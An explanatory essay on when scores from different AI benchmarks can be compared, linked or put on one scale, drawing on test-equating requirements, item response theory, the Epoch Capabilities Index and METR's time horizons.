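Past attempts to link test scores explain the pessimism. In North Carolina, researchers linked the state mathematics test to NAEP well enough to predict statewide averages. But the link needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for individual pupils. In a study of four states, the 95% interval for a pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. These tests covered the same school subject, so they had far more in common than a test that asks questions about refund rules and one that has an agent handle refunds.

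The best precedent for success is the Anchor Test Study of 1972 and 1973, which linked eight reading tests. It used about 5,000 pupils in each of 21 groups and cost a million dollars. The links were reasonably accurate, but the study was obsolete by the time its results came out because the tests had changed.

### Five requirements for interchangeable scores

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, work from a list of five requirements that a link must meet to count as equating:

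1. **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same capability.
2. **Equal reliability.** Chance affects both scores to the same degree.
3. **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
4. **Equity.** It makes no difference to a candidate which test it takes.
5. **Population invariance.** The conversion is the same for every group of candidates.

The refund tests fail the first requirement, since issuing a refund takes tool use and error handling that the questions don't involve. A high correlation wouldn't show that the tests meet it, since two scores can rise together for other reasons. A low correlation is better evidence because it can show that two tests differ. The National Research Council took even a correlation of 0.81 between two mathematics tests, among 596 pupils in Virginia, as a sign of real differences between the tests.

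Reliability here means the share of the differences between candidates' scores that isn't due to chance. Testing specialists have a saying that a weak candidate should choose the less reliable test, because it gives a better chance of a lucky score. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and an erratic system has a 60% chance of getting each item right on either test. On 1,000 questions it will practically never pass. On 50 refund jobs it will pass almost one time in ten, and if its developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the chance is 39%. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical comment on the list, objects that equal reliability seems more of a convenience than a requirement. That may be fair for averages over many candidates, but treating equal reliability as optional is a poor rule when a single system faces a pass mark.

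Even an accurate forecast fails the symmetry requirement, because it works in only one direction. PACE predicts a SWE-bench score from answers to single-step items, but its formula can't recover those answers from a SWE-bench score.

Equity would require developers to be indifferent between publishing the question score and the refund score. It fails for two systems with equal overall ability if one knows the rules well but sends badly formed requests, while the other handles tools well but is vague about the rules. The first system's developer will prefer to publish the question score, and the second's will prefer the refund score.

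To check population invariance, a tester computes the link separately for different groups and measures how much the results differ. Suppose a question score of 90% converts to a refund score of 60% for all models together, 64% for those with extra training in tool use and 56% for the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the root-mean-square difference from the overall link is 4 points. If refund scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, that difference is half a standard deviation, several times the adjustment that made North Carolina's link unsuitable for individuals. Even a link between two versions of the same benchmark can have this problem. The line that links Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 was more than 7 points off for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

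Moses also requires equal testing conditions, including the same instructions, timing and aids. An agent test can't have the same conditions as a question test, because the tools and environment are part of what the agent test measures.

### Do rules for pupils apply to models?

Some of the difficulties are smaller with models than with pupils. Pupils who take two tests may be tired for the second or have picked up hints from the first. A tester can restore a model and its environment to their starting state before each test, so the order needn't matter. A tester can also run the same model 20 times to measure the effect of chance directly, which is hardly possible with a pupil.

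Other difficulties are greater with AI models than with pupils. Studies of AI often test only ten or twenty models, many of them closely related, while school studies test thousands of pupils. There is also no obvious population of models to sample from, so "the same link for every group" has no fixed meaning until the tester names the groups.

"System A" may be a bare model when it answers questions and a model in a harness when it issues refunds, so the two scores may be for different systems. The railway can avoid this mismatch by asking the questions through the same harness.

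Links between AI tests probably also become inaccurate faster than links between school tests. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the state tests rose somewhat more than scores on NAEP, apparently because teaching shifted towards what the state tested. The National Research Council warns that a link made before such a change will give wrong predictions after it. AI developers can train directly for a popular benchmark, and they release new models every few months.

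Equity was originally about fairness to the person taking the test, which isn't the concern with a model. It still matters to buyers because developers choose which scores to publish. A practical version of equity requires that a buyer make the same decision whichever of the two scores the developer reports.

Moses reports that critics have called the full list of requirements vague, impractical and even impossible, and that its defenders describe the requirements as aspirations. The criticism is reasonable, but it mostly concerns people who need interchangeable scores. Researchers comparing AI models rarely need them, and can support weaker claims by meeting weaker conditions.

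### A graded list of comparisons

| Comparison | Conditions | Example of a permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable scores | Same capability and test plan; same harness, budget and grading; high and equal reliability; a symmetric link that holds across groups of models | "70% on form 1 means the same as 70% on form 2" |
| Common scale | Largely the same capability; shared tasks or models as anchors; roughly the same order of models on both tests | "X is ahead of Y, although they took different tests" |
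| Prediction | The same systems on both tests; errors measured on systems left out; new systems similar to the old ones | "A system with this question score will probably complete 40% to 60% of refunds" |
| Rank order | The same systems on both tests; the same conditions within each test; gaps larger than chance | "X leads on questions and Y leads on refunds" |
| No comparison | None of these sets of conditions holds | Two separate results |

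The claims get weaker from top to bottom. A test can support a weaker claim without meeting every condition for a stronger one, and the weaker claims can still be useful. For example, a company choosing between X and Y for its refund desk only needs to know that Y leads on refunds.

To put benchmarks on a common scale, testers usually fit a curve to each one, relating scores to general ability. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use such curves to connect AIME, a mathematics competition on which weak models score near zero, with MATH-500, on which strong models score near 100%. But every curve rises with ability, so they put the models in the same order on every benchmark. If X really leads on questions and Y on refunds, such a scale has to treat one of the two results as a deviation from its curve.

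A forecast also needs an error limit, which the tester should choose before looking at the data. The National Research Council's committee suggests basing the limit on the intended use, for example by requiring the link to classify 95% of pupils correctly.

The railway can't conclude from the scores of 85% and 50% alone that system A is worse at acting than at knowing. It can report both scores and, with the other four systems' scores, that A comes last on both tests.

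### Dual Exam: two scores that share no candidates

*Dual Exam* (Rao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of system. An agent looks at a scene and chooses an action. A world model takes a scene and an action and generates an image or video of the scene after the action. Agents could practise in these generated worlds at lower cost than in real ones.

The agents work in reliable test environments, while the world models receive a fixed series of actions. GPT 6 Astra scored highest of the ten agents, with 31.3 out of 100, and GPT-Image-2 scored highest of the 15 world models that attempted every scenario, with 21.7. Because the two groups were tested differently, the gap of about ten points does not by itself show that agents are ahead of world models.

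Rao and colleagues write that the design does not imply "interchangeable scores" and that the two totals aren't directly comparable. The scores can't be interchangeable because the agents faced 1,088 items and the world models faced 400 different cases, marked differently. A common scale would need shared tasks or candidates, and the two tests share neither. Predicting results on one test from the other, or comparing rankings across them, would also require the same candidates to take both.

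One could treat companies as the candidates, since OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax each have an agent and a world model with full results. Ranking the companies by their best agent and then by their best world model gives a rank correlation of 0.8. But with five companies, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in 15. At most, it would be evidence that some companies are better at building both.

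Comparisons within each test are more reliable, but they depend on the mix of tasks. Physical tasks make up 48% of the agent score and scientific ones 10%, because the collection has more physical tasks. When Rao and colleagues gave the four subject areas equal weight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth place to second, while GPT 6 Astra stayed first. The results also don't include repeated runs, so the order of the four agents scoring between 19.8 and 20.7 points is uncertain under either weighting.

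Rao and colleagues state that neither the sum nor the product of the two scores has a validated meaning, so neither is a reliable forecast of how well a pair would work together. In a pilot study, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol and the world model Seedance 2.5 worked as a pair on 150 cases and succeeded in none. In one case, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack, and partway through the world model replaced the backpack with a smaller blue pouch. Sol had scored 20.7 in the agent test, and Seedance had averaged 18.7 on the six scenarios it attempted. Multiplying these scores as if they were independent chances of success gives a predicted success rate of 3.9%, or about six successes in 150 cases. The mismatch isn't surprising, because the pilot used different cases from the two tests and neither score is a pure success rate.

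A different experiment could show whether the agent or the world model limits the pair's success more. The tester would run the pair on a set of cases, then rerun them twice, once with a reliable environment in place of the world model and once with a scripted sequence of correct actions in place of the agent. If the reliable environment raised success from 0% to 30% and the correct actions raised it to only 5%, improving the world model would be the higher priority. The two gains could be compared directly because both would measure how many cases the pair completes.

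## Scales that put short and long tasks together

The two halves of Dual Exam have no candidates in common, so nothing connects their scores. Most AI benchmarks are easier to connect, because developers run the same leading models on dozens of them. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, uses this overlap to place models and tasks on a single scale. Two widely quoted measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, use versions of it.

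### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory gives each candidate an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability levels off near 0% for much harder items and near 100% for much easier ones. The log-odds of success equal $\theta-b$, the candidate's ability minus the item's difficulty.

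As a rough example, we can treat the railway's question test as one item of difficulty 0 and its refund test as another. System A answers 85% of the questions correctly, so its ability is $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or 1.73. It issues 50% of refunds correctly, so the refund test's difficulty must also be 1.73. The formula can then predict the other systems' refund scores from their question scores.

| System | Questions | Ability | Refunds, predicted | Refunds, actual |
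|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 1.73 | 50% (used to set the difficulty) | 50% |
| B | 88% | 1.99 | 56% | 56% |
| C | 90% | 2.20 | 61% | 60% |
| D | 92% | 2.44 | 67% | 64% |
| E | 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 70% |

The predictions are good for B and C but too high for E, because the refund test separates the systems less sharply than the formula assumes. To allow for such differences, many versions of the theory multiply $\theta-b$ by a slope $a$, called the discrimination. With a slope of 0.7 for refunds, every prediction is within about two points of the actual score.

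This scale still can't show whether system A is worse at acting than at knowing, because the calculation treated A's ability as the same on both tests and the whole gap as a result of the refunds' difficulty.

### Models as anchors

The five systems could anchor the two tests because all of them took both. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used anchors on a much larger scale. They had the answers of more than 3,000 models to five single-step benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Their formula adds a floor $c$ for lucky guesses:

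$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Fitting this formula to all the items at once would have taken too much computing, so the items were split into groups of at least 100 and each group was fitted separately. Each fit has its own zero and unit, but every model had answered every item, so the models could serve as anchors to link the groups' scales.

Suppose three models have estimated abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on the first group's scale, and 1, 1.5 and 2 on the second's. The means are 0 and 1.5, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. Converting each value $x$ on the second scale to $2x - 3$ makes both the means and the standard deviations match. An item with a difficulty of 2.5 on the second scale therefore has a difficulty of 2 on the first.

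The same arithmetic would work even if the tests were unrelated. If the three abilities in the second group were 2, 1 and 1.5, the mean and standard deviation would be the same, and so would the conversion. But the weakest model on the first group would now be the strongest on the second, and no single ability could describe it. The link makes sense only if success on both groups depends on the same ability, which is plausible for items from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues made this more likely by dropping items whose results hardly correlated with a model's total score. Before linking questions to agent tasks, a tester should at least check that the anchors rank in roughly the same order on both.

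Once the items are on one scale, a tester can choose those that suit each model. With the basic formula, an item that a model has a 50% chance of passing gives about five times as much information about the model's ability as one it has a 95% chance of passing. Li and colleagues chose informative items and stopped once the estimate was precise enough, which took on average only 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items.

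Agent tasks cost far more to run, so the savings could be larger, but the tasks are harder to calibrate when a study has only ten or twenty agents. The usual formulas also assume that results on different items are independent once ability is known. That assumption fails if one wrong note can cause errors in the next twenty refunds.

### A Rosetta Stone for benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to single-step and agent benchmarks together in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Roughly ten of the benchmarks test agents, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. Most of the others are single-step tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models were poor anchors.

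Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Because only differences between capability and difficulty matter, the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

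On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, it predicts 6% and 80%. The same difference in capability produces a predicted gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 74 on the invented benchmark.

This lets the scale cover many years of progress. Old models have scores on easy benchmarks, new models have scores on hard ones, and models in between connect them. The method is less reliable at the edges. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate from the data, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

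### Average scores instead of single items

Ordinary item response theory uses a model's result on each question. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a benchmark, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. Each model therefore gets one score for MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions and one score for an agent benchmark with 100 tasks.

They note that this makes the result depend on how publishers package their questions. Suppose a system's question score implies a capability of 3 and its refund score implies 2. If both count equally, its estimated capability is 2.5. If the publisher then splits the questions into two tests of half the length and releases them separately, the system has values of 3, 3 and 2, and its estimated capability rises to 2.67, although it has answered nothing new. The actual fit is more complicated than an average, but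 splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight there as well.

An index made this way can come to give single-step skills more weight simply because there are more single-step benchmarks. Users can reasonably correct for this by choosing different benchmarks or giving some of them more weight, but the choice of weights then becomes part of the definition of capability. Item-level results would solve the splitting problem, though somebody would still have to decide how many agent tasks to include.

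### Does one number fit both kinds of test?

The formula's predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. One capability number therefore explains most of the variation in scores on these benchmarks.

A second check used METR's time horizons, which weren't among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, then tested it on the rest. Capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone, a single-step science test, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified scores had a negative $R^2$, meaning they predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks.

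The 0.85 correlation between capability and time horizon is less impressive than it looks, because both have risen steadily over the years, and any two quantities that rise with a model's release date will correlate. A harder test would check whether, among models released within a few months of one another, the more capable ones also have longer horizons.

The fitted conversion is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}.$$

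The conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of 181 minutes, while METR estimated 138 minutes on its first set of tasks and 214 on its second. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%, so the conversion is too coarse to separate leading models. Ho and colleagues found ten models within about 0.2 units of the top, a gap that corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon.

The most obvious objection to a single scale is that models have several abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their own results show it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based geography test, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A separate analysis of essentially the same data found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and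 mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

Ho and colleagues reply that a single number is simple and still predicts most scores well. That is a good defence if the aim is to track overall progress, but it doesn't help the railway. A model that is unusually good at agent work will look average in such an index, and its high agent scores will appear as a few prediction errors.

Differences between harnesses are another source of error. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with consistent setups, but most of the other scores come from outside sources that generally didn't use the same harness for every model. If a model had several results on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models that more people have tested. They left out agents built specially for SWE-bench so that these harnesses wouldn't inflate a model's estimated capability.

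Random differences between harnesses should partly cancel out across many benchmarks. But if one company always tests its models in a better harness, the formula will attribute the benefit to the models, because it has no term for the harness. Adding one would require results for the same models in several harnesses. Even then, a single term wouldn't account for cases like Qwen3.8-27B, which did badly in Goose when other models didn't.

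### The Epoch Capabilities Index in use

Epoch AI applies this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with continuously updated data and different units. In November 2026, METR used the index in a study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

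Saying that progress is "twice as fast" is meaningful only if the index is an interval scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability is one. Suppose the best model scores 1, 4 and 9 in three successive years. Progress seems to be speeding up, but the square roots of these scores, 1, 2 and 3, rank the models in the same order and show steady progress.

A defender of the index can answer that its units aren't arbitrary, because on any given benchmark, one more unit of capability always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. "Twice as fast" therefore has a definite meaning for benchmark results. Lewis's objection still applies to broader claims, such as those about how useful the models are or how much research they can do.

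Detecting an acceleration is difficult even when people agree on the units. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Other methods may do better, but a change of pace in an index needs support from other evidence.

### Human time as the unit

METR measures tasks in a unit from outside the tests, the time that a skilled person needs, whereas an index value of 2.65 means little by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion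 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single actions that take a person seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an eight-hour task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor.

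METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. By this rule, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. The suite therefore ranges from effectively single-step items to heavily stateful tasks.

For most tasks, METR hires professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

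$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how fast success falls with each doubling of $t$. This is the item response formula with $\log_2 h$ as the ability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. The following figures are for an agent with a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.7.

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
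|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

When an agent with a two-hour horizon repeats a two-hour task, it may get the same result every time, or its results may vary. GPT-5 showed both patterns on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

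### When short and long tasks fit one curve

This method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, and if each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty, whether from 10 seconds to 20 or from five hours to ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call these conditions predictiveness and comparability. They checked both on METR's results for 26 models by replacing the straight line in $\log_2 t$ with a curve that could bend to fit the data.

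Overall, the time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for the models well, but their success rate barely fell between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If an agent passes 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, a four-point improvement on both raises its 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger improvement.

On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two versions nearly coincide. The flat stretch is therefore a problem mainly for the early part of METR's trend.

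Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks well, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

The time a person needs for a task predicts models' success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's tests of video understanding, which found little relation between the two, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Different things slow down people and models. METR observes that agents often write a program in one go where a person would work step by step, and that they need to look up less. Human time can still be a useful scale for software tasks, where it has predicted difficulty well, but researchers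 need to check whether it does so in each new field.

### Errors in the human times

Many of the human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

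The trend is steadier because a constant error cancels out. If every human time is too low by a factor of 2.3, horizons of one and two hours become 2.3 and 4.6 hours, and the second is still double the first. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

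Changing the tasks can also affect the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons for the same models on both the old suite of 170 tasks and the new suite of 228.

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

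GPT-5's time horizon is 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and accepts the change to get a better suite.

METR also changed its testing software, or harness, at the same time. On the old tasks, this alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 had reliably higher success rates in the old software. On the new suite, the three models that METR ran in both the old and new software showed only small differences, so METR concludes that most of the change came from the tasks and from chance.

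METR also uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness for each model. This is a fair way to find out what a model can do with good support, but the resulting horizon measures the model and its harness together.

### Too few long tasks

The curve is least certain at the long end, where the newest models are. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

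METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old suite's, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Horizons from the two suites may not be directly comparable, since changing the tasks in January also altered the trend.

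Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because much research work has no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments worse than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Such a rating can't go on the same curve as the other tasks because it has no pass rate and depends on a few experts' judgement. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

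### From the suite to real work

People often use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these estimates with figures from inside AI companies. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal research work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's.

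By Ho and colleagues' conversion, this 33-fold gap corresponds to 0.95 units of capability, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Some of the gap may come from extrapolating the link between the index and horizons beyond the lengths METR could measure reliably. Much of the rest probably reflects differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to the work. An employee's task often depends on knowledge of the project and on other people. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

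Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against using METR's horizons to forecast what agents can do in a company, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The railway would have to time its own staff on its own jobs before it could learn anything about refunds from a horizon.

Cotra raises a different doubt, that very long tasks may be little harder than long ones because they can be divided up. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is almost impossible to divide among people, but a month of software work usually splits into smaller jobs for several people. If an agent could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, a group of agents might manage projects of almost any length. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. To the extent that it works, human time would stop predicting difficulty at the long end,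 as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent's horizon could then jump from weeks to years after a small improvement in its ability.
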